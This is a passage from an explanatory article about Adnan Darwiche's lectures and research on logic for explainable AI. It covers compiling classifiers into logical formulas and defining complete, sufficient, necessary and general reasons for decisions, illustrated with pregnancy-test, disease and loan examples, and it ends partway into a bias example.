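# Adnan Darwiche's public lectures and tutorials on logic for explainable AI

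## The lectures and the questions they ask

Adnan Darwiche is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he directs the Automated Reasoning Group and formerly chaired the department. He wrote the textbook *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* and used to edit the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Since 2018 he has given public lectures, seminars and tutorials on explainable AI, the field that tries to explain the decisions of learned programs to people. His approach relies on symbolic logic. Many of the recordings are free on his group's YouTube channel.

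### A classifier with three tests

Darwiche wants to explain programs called classifiers. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023), the fullest statement of the theory, introduces them with the example of pregnancy testing. A patient takes a urine test, a blood test and a scanning test, and each comes back positive or negative. The three tests are the *features*, and one patient's set of results is an *instance*. There are eight possible instances (2 × 2 × 2). The classifier uses the results to compute the probability that the patient is pregnant. Its *decision* is the class it puts her in, which is "yes" if that probability is at least 0.90 and "no" otherwise.

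This classifier is a naive Bayes model, the simplest sort of Bayesian network (a graph that encodes a probability distribution over several variables). In *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, Darwiche (2020) works through the same example with a patient called Susan, and his analysis of her case determines the classifier's decision for all eight combinations of test results. A positive scan always gives a "yes". After a negative scan, the result is "yes" only if the blood and urine tests are both positive. Five of the eight combinations therefore give a "yes" and three give a "no". Although the classifier computes with probabilities, logic can describe this finite list of decisions exactly, without reference to the classifier's internals, and the rest of the lectures depend on this.

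Darwiche uses the word "classifier" broadly, for any function that assigns every instance to one of a finite number of classes. This includes decision trees (flowcharts of questions), random forests (sets of decision trees whose votes are combined), Bayesian networks and neural networks. The tutorial uses a second example, a decision tree that tests a patient's age and body mass index, to show how to handle numeric features, which can take endlessly many values. The tree compares these numbers only with fixed cut-offs, which divide age into three ranges and body mass index into four. It therefore treats two patients in the same ranges identically, and twelve combinations of ranges cover everybody.

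### Three questions about one decision

Suppose Susan tests positive on all three tests and the classifier decides that she is pregnant. The tutorial poses three questions about a decision like this:

1. What is the reason for the decision?
2. What minimal part of the instance guarantees the decision?
3. What minimal change to the instance would lead to a different decision?

The questions about Susan's case can be answered by hand. The reason for the decision is that her scan was positive, or that her blood and urine tests were both positive. The second question therefore has two answers, the scan alone or the other two tests together. Given the positive scan, the decision would be the same whatever the blood and urine tests showed. For the third question, two results would have to change, the scan and either one of the other tests, because changing only one result would leave either the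 scan positive or the other two tests positive.

The second question, what guaranteed the decision, is useful to someone checking whether it rested on something improper or on very little. Someone who has just been refused a loan will care more about the third, what has to change to get a different decision. Darwiche notes that a different decision may not be enough, since an applicant approved for a small loan wants changes that lead to a large one, not to a refusal.

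He deliberately starts with the first question because, in his treatment, its answer is a logical formula from which the answers to the other two can be computed. He closes the tutorial by saying that "instance abstraction" must be the core of any well-founded theory of explanation. By this he means replacing the particular instance with the most general description of it that still accounts for the decision, as "positive scan, or positive blood and urine" does for Susan. This is a judgment about how to organize the subject more than a result. He acknowledges that earlier definitions did without instance abstraction. He and two colleagues had given one for the second question in 2018, and other researchers had given one for the third. He argues that the new arrangement makes the meanings clearer and the computations easier.

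With eight instances, a reader can check all this by hand. Another of his examples is a neural network that reads black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, for which there are 2<sup>256</sup> possible instances. The questions are the same, but nobody can list that many cases, and most of the technical work in the lectures goes into answering the questions without listing them.

### From checking models to explaining decisions

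Darwiche was not yet using these three questions on November 7, 2018, when he gave an hour-long public lecture at the University of Southern California (USC). CAIS, the university's center for AI in society, hosted the lecture, which also counted towards a research colloquium for students. The abstract, in USC CAIS's *Explaining and Verifying AI Systems* (2018), covers one kind of classifier, the Bayesian network, and gives verification as much weight as explanation. Verifying a classifier here means proving that all of its decisions have some property that its makers want.

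According to USC CAIS's write-up, Darwiche presented two sorts of explanation and then turned to checks on whole models. One check was on a model that predicted from exam answers whether a student would pass. If Susan's correct answers include all of Jack's, and Jack passes, then Susan should pass too. Logicians call this property monotonicity. His tools can test for it in quadratic time (the work grows with the square of the size of the classifier's logical form), and they produce a counterexample if the property fails. The exam model failed the test. More strangely, when two patients differed only in that one had a personal history, a cancer classifier predicted a benign tumor for the patient with the history and a malignant one for the patient without.

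These cases are among the most persuasive in any of the talks, because the fault is obvious even to someone who knows no logic, and an accuracy test on sample data could easily miss it. Explanation at this stage had the practical purpose of catching mistakes before a model went into use.

In 2019 Darwiche spoke for about 42 minutes at IJCAI, a major international AI conference (Darwiche, *Reasoning about the behavior of AI systems*, 2019), and on December 9 he gave an evening public lecture under the same title in South Africa. His abstract for that lecture (University of Cape Town, *Reasoning about the behavior of AI systems*, 2019) widens the range of classifiers from Bayesian networks to include neural networks and random forests. It also introduces questions about bias and about robustness, which is the smallest number of features that must change for a decision to change. In both the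 USC and Cape Town abstracts, Darwiche also proposed a new family of models, as expressive as neural networks, whose structure comes from knowledge of the domain and whose behavior has some guarantees however they are trained. His later abstracts on explanation omit this proposal, and he concentrated instead on classifiers that other people had already built and wanted to understand.

Darwiche introduced the word "reasons" into his lectures six weeks after Cape Town, in a 50-minute invited talk at PADL on January 21, 2020. PADL is a symposium on declarative programming languages held alongside POPL, a larger programming-languages conference. In the abstract for *Symbolic Reasoning About Machine Learning Systems*, he announced a new theory of the reasons behind decisions and a new kind of circuit, the "reason circuit", to compute with them. He also claimed that the reasons behind an unbiased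 decision can sometimes reveal that the classifier is biased. With this talk, the focus of his lectures began to shift from the classifier as a whole to the single decision.

Darwiche followed with a longer survey in June 2020 at PODS, a symposium on the principles of database systems. It is available as a fifteen-page paper and a recording of nearly an hour and a half. He described three jobs for logic in AI: a basis for computation, a way of learning from data and knowledge together, and a tool for reasoning about what machine learning systems do. Explanation belongs to the third job, and he introduced it with questions about loans. Why did the system decline Maya's application? Would reversing the decision take many changes to her application? Is an applicant guaranteed approval if she differs from an approved one only in having a higher income? He gave much the same three-part survey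 in an undated talk at Imperial College London.

Maya's first question remains the first in the tutorial. Her second was about *how many* changes, but by 2023 it had become a question about *which* changes, whose answer an applicant can act on. None of the tutorial's three questions corresponds to the guarantee about income, because that guarantee concerns every decision the classifier could make rather than a particular one.

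Shorter recordings document the steps between. Underline, a company that hosts conference videos, has "On the Reasons Behind Decisions", a talk of about twelve minutes that Darwiche gave for a European AI conference in 2020. In 2021 he gave a 47-minute lecture called "Reasoning about what was learned" at ICLA, a logic conference. For IJCAI in 2022, Darwiche and Marquis recorded an eleven-minute presentation of *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and its Applications to Explainable AI*, which explains the logical operator that the theory now uses to extract reasons.

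By the time of his online seminar on April 29, 2022, at the DIMACS research center at Rutgers University, Darwiche had combined these parts into one theory. His abstract, in DIMACS's *Explaining the Decisions of AI Systems* (2022), centers the theory on the "complete reason", the weakest condition, built from the instance's own feature values, that still guarantees the decision. The complete reason answers the first question, and one consults it to answer questions about explanation, robustness and bias. Darwiche also promised a meaning for these notions that does not depend on the type of classifier, which takes the work from a toolkit for Bayesian networks to a general theory. The seminar, listed at an hour and a quarter, is on video.

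Darwiche presented the tutorial in Boston in June 2023 at LICS, a leading conference on logic in computer science. The paper is eleven pages long. An expanded video lasts nearly two hours, and Class Central's catalogue entry, *Logic for Explainable AI*, divides it into twenty parts. These are grouped under two "theories of explanation". The first uses only the instance's own feature values. The second also allows sets and ranges of values, so an explanation can include "age 18 or over" instead of only the range that the patient is in. The two theories agree whenever every feature has two values, as in the pregnancy example.

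In 2018 Darwiche began by turning the classifier into a logical form and then showed what one could do with it. He opens the 2023 video with a few parts on representing classifiers by formulas, but doesn't explain how to obtain those formulas until part nineteen. The explanation also comes late in the paper, just before the closing remarks. This order suits an audience of logicians and makes the theory independent of any one technique for producing formulas. The drawback is that the tutorial leaves out the faulty exam and cancer models, which showed what the method was good for, and relies mostly on small examples that he made up or borrowed to illustrate definitions.

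On January 12, 2024, Darwiche gave a virtual lecture for UNESCO's World Logic Day at the invitation of the Vienna Center for Logic and Algorithms (VCLA), announced in VCLA's *World Logic Day Lecture* (2024). He presented explainable AI as one of several uses of logic as a "calculus of events". On January 24, 2025, he gave a seminar in Corvallis, Oregon, which Oregon State University announced as *Explainable AI with Guarantees*. This time the promise of certainty was in the title. The abstract offers case studies and a comparison with widely used approximate explanations, which the LICS paper had mentioned only in a closing remark. The university links to a recording. The notice for another speaker's talk on logic-based explanation, at the Université du Québec à Montréal, lists Darwiche's tutorial among its three references.

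### Models and fitted functions

While giving the early talks, Darwiche also made a broader argument about AI in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), which he circulated as a preprint and which became the cover article of *Communications of the ACM* in October 2018 (UCLA Samueli Newsroom, *Whereto AI?*, 2018). The essay contrasts two ways of building an intelligent system. In the model-based approach, people represent knowledge about the world and the system reasons with it. In the function-based approach, they fit a function to examples of inputs and outputs, usually with a neural network, and the system evaluates the function. Darwiche illustrates the difference with a balloon that lifts a lever as somebody blows air into it. With enough measurements, one can fit a function that predicts the lever's height from the amount of air. But the function cannot predict what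 happens if somebody pinches the balloon, because it contains nothing about how the device works. Darwiche thought the successes of deep learning had shown that some perception tasks were simpler than researchers had believed, and he wanted to fuse the two approaches. Fitted functions can now do far more than the tasks he had in mind, but his point about explanation does not depend on the limits of what they can do.

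Some of the talks draw on the essay. USC CAIS reported him saying, a month after the essay was published, that machine learning tends to fit functions rather than build models. The PODS paper quotes the essay in its conclusion, on the need for researchers trained in both traditions. The 2023 tutorial does not cite the essay and uses "model-based" in a different sense, to describe explanations computed from full knowledge of the classifier, regardless of what the classifier represents about the world.

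In the essay, Darwiche also pointed out that explanations of a fitted function can mention only the function's inputs, a warning that applies to the lectures. If a function predicts from a list of inputs whether an alarm will sound, the explanation may be "fire", which leaves open whether fire triggers the alarm through heat or smoke. Someone who knows it is smoke can foresee that a visiting smoker may set it off. The formulas in the tutorial have the same limit because they contain only features. In the PODS paper, he left this restriction in place and argued that learned systems are now "additional inhabitants of the real world", with causal mechanisms of their own, and so worth reasoning about for their own sake. On that view, Susan's positive scan fully explains why the classifier answered "yes", but judging whether the scan is good evidence of pregnancy requires knowledge about scans.

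## Turning a learned classifier into logic

All the lectures depend on the claim that logic can reproduce a classifier's decisions exactly. Darwiche does this with *class formulas*. A classifier has one for each class, and exactly one of them is true of any instance. In the pregnancy example, the class formula for "yes" is "positive scan, or positive blood and urine tests". The formula for "no" is "negative scan, and at least one negative blood or urine test". Working out these formulas from the classifier is called *compilation*.

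Class formulas leave out the classifier's confidence. Patients with computed probabilities of 0.91 and 0.99 satisfy the same "yes" formula.

### Cutting numbers into ranges

The tutorial's decision tree for age and body mass index (BMI) has its cut-offs at 18 and 40 for age, and at 25, 27 and 30 for BMI. Its class formula for "yes" is true of a patient who is

- under 18, with a BMI of at least 30; or
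- at least 18 but under 40, with a BMI of at least 27; or
- at least 40, with a BMI of at least 25.

Replacing exact numbers with ranges (*discretization*) changes none of the tree's decisions. The same is true of a random forest if the ranges are based on the cut-offs from all its trees. Darwiche mentions forests in which a single feature had thousands of ranges.

Discretization is exact only because trees compare one feature at a time with a fixed number. If a classifier instead adds two measurements and outputs "yes" when the total is at least 1, some combinations of ranges will contain both "yes" and "no" instances, however finely one divides each measurement into ranges. One would have to round the measurements before classifying them, and the class formulas would then describe the rounded classifier instead of the original.

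### Bayesian networks

Compiling the pregnancy classifier is easy with eight instances, but the number of instances doubles with every extra test. Chan and Darwiche found a way to compile naive Bayes classifiers without listing every instance in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012, first presented in 2003). They work with log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because each test result then changes a running total by a fixed amount, whatever the other results are. The total starts at the log-odds of the *prior*, the probability of pregnancy before any tests, which is 0.87 in the example. The decision is "yes" if the final total is at least 2.197, the log-odds of the 0.90 threshold.

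The decision depends only on which side of 2.197 the total falls. In this example, the lowest total among the "yes" instances is 3.327, and the highest among the "no" instances is 0.619. Every total could therefore fall by as much as 1.130, or rise by anything less than 1.578, without changing a decision. Expressed as a probability, the prior can lie anywhere from 0.684 up to (but not including) 0.970. Chan and Darwiche call this range the *equivalence interval*. Cutting the urine test's false negative rate from 27% to 10% and its false positive rate from 10.7% to 5% would not change any decisions either.

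To compile the classifier, the algorithm fixes the test results one at a time. After a positive urine test and a negative blood test, the probability of pregnancy is 0.948, which becomes the prior for a smaller classifier that uses only the scan. If the urine test is negative and the blood test positive, the prior is 0.924. These two sub-classifiers have different priors but make the same decisions, "yes" after a positive scan and "no" after a negative one, so the algorithm builds only one and uses it for both cases. The same sub-classifier also works when both tests are negative, since the decision again matches the scan. The result is a *decision graph*, a flowchart like a decision tree except that separate branches can rejoin.

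The algorithm uses equivalence intervals because comparing two sub-classifiers instance by instance would take far too long in a large classifier. Each sub-classifier has an interval, usually different from that of the whole classifier, which the algorithm computes from the intervals of the smaller sub-classifiers below it. Whenever the search reaches a new combination of results, the algorithm checks whether the running total falls inside the interval of a sub-classifier it has already built for the same remaining tests. If so, it reuses that sub-classifier.

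With *n* yes-or-no features, the work grows at worst roughly as 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> instead of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Chan and Darwiche thought this made classifiers with up to 50 features practical, and the decision graphs of real classifiers were often much smaller than the worst case. A classifier learned from a mushroom dataset had 22 features and about 10<sup>14</sup> possible instances, but its decision graph had only 43,638 nodes.

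Naive Bayes is the easiest case because the features are independent once the class is known. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), Shih, Choi and Darwiche extended compilation to networks that connect the class to the features through a tree of hidden variables. A 2019 method compiled networks of any structure, but it only handled classifiers with two classes and could take hours.

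*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, March 2026) presents a much faster algorithm that also handles more than two classes. It too fixes features a few at a time, but it tries to determine the class before it has fixed them all. After fixing some features, it checks whether the instance can still belong to class A by comparing A with the other classes under every possible state of the hidden variables that link the fixed features to the remaining ones. If some class B is at least as probable as A in all of those states, no values of the remaining features can make A more probable than B, so the algorithm doesn't need to try them.

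Zhang and Darwiche tested this on 554 problems from five networks, with up to 30 features and a limit of four hours per problem. The new algorithm solved 492, and the 2019 algorithm solved 166. On one problem with 22 features, the time fell from 24,374 seconds (nearly seven hours) to 30 seconds. That classifier puts 1,719,892 of its 4,194,304 possible instances in the target class, and a circuit of 2,453 nodes describes them exactly. There is less evidence for classifiers with more than two classes, because all 554 problems have two. The paper demonstrates that case on a made-up medical classifier with three classes and 18 instances.

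### Trees, forests and tractable circuits

Compiling a decision tree takes little more than reading its paths. Each path from the top to a "yes" gives a list of conditions, and the class formula joins these lists with "or". The formula for the age and BMI tree comes from this method. In a decision graph, where branches rejoin, there can be exponentially more paths than nodes, so Darwiche builds a circuit that follows the shape of the graph and stores each shared part once.

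Some ways of writing a correct formula make questions about it much easier to answer. A *tractable circuit* is a formula stored in a form that allows quick answers to certain questions, though the circuit is often larger as a result. In his 2020 survey, Darwiche describes several kinds of tractable circuit and lists programs, called knowledge compilers, that convert ordinary formulas into them.

For explanation, the useful property is that the alternatives joined by any "or" have no features in common. Computing the complete reason for a decision, which answers the first of the tutorial's three questions, then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. The pregnancy formula already has this property, since the scan appears on one side of the "or" and the other two tests on the other. The age and BMI formula lacks it, because all three alternatives mention both features. But one can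 rewrite it as three requirements that must all hold:

- the patient is at least 18, or has a BMI of at least 30;
- the patient is under 18 or at least 40, or has a BMI of at least 27;
- the patient is under 40, or has a BMI of at least 25.

These are true of the same patients as before, and now every "or" has age on one side and BMI on the other. Darwiche's construction produces this form directly from any decision tree that tests each feature at most once on a path.

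A random forest adds a vote. With three trees and two classes, the forest's "yes" formula is true when the "yes" formulas of at least two trees are true. Writing out every possible majority soon becomes hopeless as the number of trees grows. In February 2026, Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, solved this with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that each put two values in order. If "true" counts as larger than "false", the larger of two values is their "or" and the smaller is their "and". Feeding in the "yes" formulas of eight trees therefore produces eight new formulas, of which the fourth is true exactly when at least four trees vote "yes". (A tied instance belongs to both classes, which happened in fewer than 1% of the cases tested.)

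With more than two classes, whether a class wins depends on how the remaining votes are split. A class with four votes out of ten wins if the other two classes have three each, but loses if one of them has five. Ji and Darwiche build a circuit for each pair of classes that is true when the first has at least as many votes as the second, and join the relevant circuits with "and".

They tested the method on 19 public datasets with at most 34 features, using forests of 15 to 100 trees, none more than four levels deep. Compiling all the class formulas of a forest took at most 7.11 seconds. With 1,000 trees, the slowest forest took 323.9 seconds.

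These plain circuits are exact, but they don't allow fast explanation. Different trees test the same features, so the alternatives joined by "or" overlap again once the votes are combined. Converting the circuits back to a tractable form was much harder. Ji and Darwiche did so for forests of 50 or more trees on 12 of the 19 datasets, and used smaller forests for the other seven. They have no useful bound on how long the conversion can take. The table gives their results for five of the datasets, with sizes and times averaged over the classes.

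| Dataset | Features | Trees | Nodes, plain circuit | Nodes, tractable form | Seconds per class, tractable form | Sufficient reasons per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 100 | 8,851 | 119 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 9,407 | 293,176 | 2,227.6 | 3.5 |
| waveform-21 | 21 | 9 | 551 | 341,053 | 156.1 | 44.6 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 288 | 581,795 | 454.7 | 761.0 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 3,154.9 | 40.3 |

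The number of trees is a poor predictor of how hard the conversion is. A hundred trees for the iris data took four seconds per class, while 25 trees for the wine data, with only 403 nodes in total, took most of an hour. However, each classifier needs to be converted only once. After that, finding all the sufficient reasons for a decision (the minimal sets of feature values that guarantee it) took less than a second on average for 15 of the 19 datasets.

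The ionosphere data was the worst case. Its decisions had 761 sufficient reasons on average, and listing them took 77 seconds per decision. Each reason is guaranteed to be sufficient for the decision, but nobody will read them all, so someone still has to choose which to show.

The robustness results were more worrying. On every dataset, changing fewer than two features was enough on average to flip a decision. But robustness counts only how many features change, not by how much. Changing a patient's age from 20 to 70 counts as one change, so a low score doesn't show that small measurement errors would flip the decision.

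### Binary neural networks

Neural networks are harder to compile because their neurons normally pass real numbers to one another. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided this by restricting the network to inputs of 0 or 1 and neurons with a *step activation*, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Every signal is then 0 or 1, so every neuron computes a logical function.

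One of their examples is a neuron with inputs A, B and C that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. If C is 0, either A or B is enough to reach the threshold. If C is 1, both are needed. The neuron is equivalent to the formula "(not C, and A or B) or (C and A and B)", which contains no weights.

A neuron of this kind adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold, just as a naive Bayes classifier does, so Chan and Darwiche's algorithm can compile it. Compiling such a neuron is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. But if the weights and the threshold are whole numbers, compilation takes time O(*nW*), where *n* is the number of inputs and *W* is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Whole numbers help because they limit how many values the running total can take, so partial inputs that reach the same total can share a node.

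Real weights must first be converted to whole numbers by multiplying them by a constant and dropping the remaining decimals. Multiplying by 10 turns the example's weights into 11, 9 and −10 and its threshold into 5, so *W* is 35. Multiplying by 100 keeps another digit and raises *W* to 367. Each further digit multiplies the work by about ten. With fewer digits, the formula is exact for the rounded neuron but may give different outputs from the original neuron.

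Shi and colleagues measured this trade-off on single neurons with 256 inputs, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones in 16-by-16-pixel images. The neurons were still 98.6% accurate with two digits of precision and about 97.8% accurate with one. With five digits, all ten attempts to compile them ran out of memory.

Once each neuron has been compiled into a circuit, the circuits are connected in the same way as the neurons. The combined circuit reproduces the network but usually isn't tractable, so a knowledge compiler has to rebuild it gate by gate. Shi and colleagues did this for a network that distinguished zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy, and obtained a tractable circuit of 5,900 nodes.

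A tractable circuit makes it possible to measure properties of a network over all 2<sup>256</sup> possible images. Shi and colleagues trained two networks of identical design to tell ones from twos, starting from different random numbers. Their accuracies, 98.18% and 96.93%, were too close to suggest much difference between them. But over all possible images, flipping a decision took an average of 11.77 pixel changes for the first network and only 3.62 for the second. Most of those images look like noise, and on real test images the gap was smaller, 4.47 against 2.61.

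In the tutorial, Darwiche says that the whole-number method made it possible to compile neural networks with hundreds of inputs, citing the digit networks as examples. The 2020 paper supports a narrower claim. Shi and colleagues compiled the digit networks with the older exact algorithm and tested the whole-number method only on single neurons. The images have 256 pixels, but the networks scan them through small windows, so no neuron has more than nine inputs. The result shows that networks with many input pixels can be compiled when their neurons are small and simple, but it is much weaker evidence about networks whose neurons each have hundreds of inputs.

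### Which classifiers the method covers

The method, as Darwiche teaches it, covers classifiers whose features have finitely many values, or whose numeric features can be divided into ranges without changing any decision. In his abstract for Imperial College London, he limits the claim to "some common machine learning classifiers over discrete features". He promises results for "some types of neural networks" in both the tutorial and the 2025 abstract for Oregon State University, but the part of the tutorial video on compilation lists only binary networks. For networks that use low-precision numbers, he refers to work by other researchers, most of which is about verifying networks rather than explaining their decisions.

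The tutorial, the abstracts of his talks and the two 2026 papers do not extend the method to large neural networks or language models. The claim behind the lectures still applies to them in principle. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, and if it always picks the most probable next word, it sorts them into finitely many classes. Class formulas for it therefore exist, but nobody has a practical way to compute them. Its neurons output real numbers, so they are not logical functions that one could compile separately and connect. Rounding those outputs to 0 or 1 would produce a different model, and each neuron would still have thousands of inputs.

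## What counts as the reason for a decision

The tutorial's first question is about the reason for a decision. Darwiche rejects as trivial the answer that an instance gets a "yes" because the "yes" class formula is true of it, since this answer is the same for every instance in the class.

One of his examples is a decision tree that judges whether patients are susceptible to a disease. Its features are diabetes (yes or no), weight (underweight, normal or overweight) and blood type (A, B, AB or O). The tree gives a "yes" to a patient who has diabetes and is also

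- overweight, with any blood type;
- of normal weight, with type A or B; or
- underweight, with type A, B or AB.

Nine of the 24 possible patients fit this description. Two of them, Lara and Rob, have diabetes and blood type A, but Lara is overweight and Rob is underweight. The class formula gives the same explanation for both decisions, although Lara would get a "yes" with any blood type and Rob would not.

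### The complete reason

The *complete reason* is specific to Lara because it contains only her feature values, which are diabetes, overweight and type A. It is the weakest such condition that guarantees the decision, meaning that all the others imply it. Lara's complete reason is "diabetes, and either overweight or type A", and Rob's is "diabetes and type A".

Even with this restriction, the complete reason is sometimes the whole class formula. This happened with Susan in the pregnancy example, because all three of her test results counted towards a "yes". For a patient with a positive scan and a negative blood test, the complete reason is just "positive scan".

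Darwiche and Marquis found an operator that computes the complete reason from the class formula, one feature at a time. For features with any number of values, it is

∀x<sub>i</sub>·Δ = Δ|x<sub>i</sub> · ∏<sub>j≠i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> + Δ|x<sub>j</sub>)

Here Δ is the class formula, x<sub>i</sub> is the instance's own value for some feature X, and the x<sub>j</sub> are the other possible values of X. Δ|x<sub>j</sub> is what remains of the formula after setting X to x<sub>j</sub>. The dot means "and", the plus sign means "or", and ∏ joins one bracket for each x<sub>j</sub> with "and". The result is true of a patient if the formula holds with X set to x<sub>i</sub> and, for every other value x<sub>j</sub>, either the patient has x<sub>i</sub> or the formula also holds with X set to x<sub>j</sub>. The only value of X left in the result is x<sub>i</sub>.

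Lara's complete reason takes three steps:

1. **Diabetes.** Without diabetes the class formula is false, so the bracket for "no diabetes" reduces to "diabetes". The formula stays as it was.
2. **Weight.** Setting weight to overweight leaves "diabetes". Normal weight leaves "diabetes, and type A or B", and underweight leaves "diabetes, and type A, B or AB". The operator combines these into "diabetes, and (overweight, or type A or B), and (overweight, or type A, B or AB)". The last bracket adds nothing to the one before it, so the result is "diabetes, and either overweight or type A or B".
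3. **Blood type.** Types A and B both leave "diabetes". Types AB and O leave "diabetes and overweight". The result is "diabetes, and either overweight or type A".

The order of the steps makes no difference. Nor does the type of classifier, since the operator needs only the class formula.

The calculation is much shorter if the alternatives joined by every "or" share no features, the property that made some circuits useful for explanation. The operator then works on each piece of the formula separately. It reduces a set of values that includes the instance's value to that value alone, and replaces any other set with false.

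### Sufficient and necessary reasons

The answers to the tutorial's other two questions come from two standard concepts in logic. An *implicant* of a formula is a list of conditions, joined by "and", that guarantees the formula. It is *prime* if no weaker list guarantees it. An *implicate* is a list of alternatives, joined by "or", at least one of which must hold whenever the formula holds. It is prime if no stronger list has this property.

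The prime implicants of the complete reason are the *sufficient reasons* for the decision. Lara has two:

- diabetes and overweight;
- diabetes and type A.

Given her diabetes and her weight, her blood type is irrelevant. Given her diabetes and her blood type, her weight is irrelevant.

The prime implicates of the complete reason are the *necessary reasons*. Lara has two of these as well:

- diabetes;
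- overweight or type A.

Joining the sufficient reasons with "or" gives the complete reason again, and so does joining the necessary reasons with "and". A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, but *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) proves that a decision made by a decision tree has at most as many necessary reasons as the tree has end points that give a different decision.

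To change a decision, one has to violate a necessary reason. Lara's reason "diabetes" can be violated in only one way, which changes the decision to "no". Violating "overweight or type A" means changing both her weight and her blood type, which leaves six possibilities. The table gives the decision for each, assuming she still has diabetes.

| New weight | Type B | Type AB | Type O |
|---|---|---|---|
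| Normal | yes | no | no |
| Underweight | yes | yes | no |

Only three of the six violations change the decision. A necessary reason guarantees that at least one violation will change the decision, but it doesn't identify which one. It also guarantees that no smaller part of that violation would be enough.

Darwiche and Ji interpret the other three cases as the same decision made for a different reason. They call two instances *congruent* if the values they share guarantee the decision. Lara and an underweight diabetic with type B share only their diabetes, which doesn't guarantee the decision, so they aren't congruent. The complete reason is true of exactly the instances congruent with the original. Lara's complete reason covers six of the nine patients who get a "yes", and the other three are those marked "yes" in the table.

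This explains the failures logically, but it doesn't help someone who wants a different decision. In another of Darwiche and Ji's examples, a college rejects an applicant with a medium grade average and a failed essay. One necessary reason is "medium grades or failed essay". Passing the essay with either high or low grades would violate this reason, but the college would admit the applicant with high grades and still reject the applicant with low ones.

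### General reasons

Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, fixed this by letting an explanation contain sets of values, as long as each set includes the instance's own value. "Type A or B" is now allowed for Lara, because she has type A. The *general reason* is the weakest condition of this kind that guarantees the decision. Its operator is simpler than the other one:

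∀̄x<sub>i</sub>·Δ = Δ|x<sub>i</sub> · Δ

This keeps the class formula and adds the requirement that it must also hold after setting X to the instance's own value.

The prime implicates of the general reason give the *general necessary reasons*, after discarding any whose features include all the features of another and at least one more. Lara has three:

- diabetes;
- overweight, or type A, B or AB;
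- underweight or overweight, or type A or B.

The only way to violate the middle reason is to change Lara's blood type to O and her weight to normal or underweight. To violate the last, her weight must become normal and her blood type AB or O. These violations account for exactly the three "no" entries in the table. Ji and Darwiche proved that *every* violation of a general necessary reason changes the decision. This guarantee is about the classifier, not about what a patient can do, since Lara can't change her blood type.

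General sufficient reasons come from the prime implicants in the same way. Lara's are "diabetes and overweight" and "diabetes, and type A or B". The second is more informative than "diabetes and type A" because it shows that type B would have led to the same decision.

Sets of values matter most when the features are numbers. In the tutorial's tree for age and BMI, a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28 gets a "yes". The tree's cut-offs put this patient in the ranges of 40 or over for age and at least 27 but under 30 for BMI. The complete reason is that the patient is in both ranges, which only repeats the instance.

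The general reason is easy to work out from the three requirements in the tree's class formula, because the general operator can treat each piece of them separately. It leaves a range alone if the range includes the patient's value and deletes it otherwise:

- "At least 18, or a BMI of at least 30" becomes "at least 18".
- "Under 18 or at least 40, or a BMI of at least 27" stays as it is.
- "Under 40, or a BMI of at least 25" becomes "a BMI of at least 25".

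Together these mean that the patient is at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25. At the age of 42, the patient would lose the "yes" only with a BMI below 25. The complete reason gives the necessary reason "a BMI of at least 27 but under 30", which the patient could violate by gaining weight without changing the decision.

The general reason is still narrower than the class formula here. A patient under 18 with a BMI of 32 also gets a "yes", but would get a "no" with the 42-year-old's BMI of 28, so the general reason excludes that patient. Lara's general reason, however, is true of all nine patients who get a "yes", so it is logically equivalent to the class formula that Darwiche had dismissed as trivial. The useful information is in the general sufficient and necessary reasons derived from her general reason.

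Features with only two values need no such repair, because every violation of an ordinary necessary reason then changes the decision.

### Aiming for a particular decision

An applicant who wants a large loan instead of a small one could violate a necessary reason and end up with no loan. Darwiche solves this by merging the classes "small loan" and "declined", joining their formulas with "or". This gives a classifier with only two decisions, "large loan" and "anything else". The applicant is now in the class "anything else" and can leave it only by getting a large loan. The general necessary reasons for being in that class therefore give minimal changes that are certain to lead to a large loan.

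The same method works for any target. Merging all the other classes and asking why the instance is in the merged class amounts to asking why the classifier did not make the desired decision.

### Three white pixels

A striking example of a sufficient reason in the lectures comes from a network that Shi and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. For one correctly classified zero, they computed the shortest sufficient reason for the decision, which was 3 white pixels out of 256. The network classifies any image with those three pixels white as a zero, whatever the other 253 look like. Such images make up one in eight of all possible black-and-white images of this size.

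Shi and colleagues then filled in the remaining pixels to make a picture that looked like a one. The network still classified it as a zero, as the sufficient reason guaranteed. They did the reverse with a correctly classified image of a one. Its shortest sufficient reason was larger, with patches of black pixels on the left and right and two white pixels in the center. Other pairs of digits gave similar results.

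They concluded that the network had not learned the conceptual difference between a zero and a one, but had found pixels that separate the two in the training images. The network's high accuracy did not reveal this, because test images resemble training images and rarely contain a one with white pixels in those three places. But the guarantee also covers images that look nothing like handwriting. A network could do well on real handwriting and still have very short sufficient reasons, so the result is better evidence of how easily somebody could fool the network than of how often it will fail in ordinary use.

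### Testing for bias

Darwiche claimed at PADL that an unbiased decision can reveal that a classifier is biased. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) proved this in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. They start with a list of protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, that should not affect the decision. A decision is biased if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision.

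One example is a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected features.

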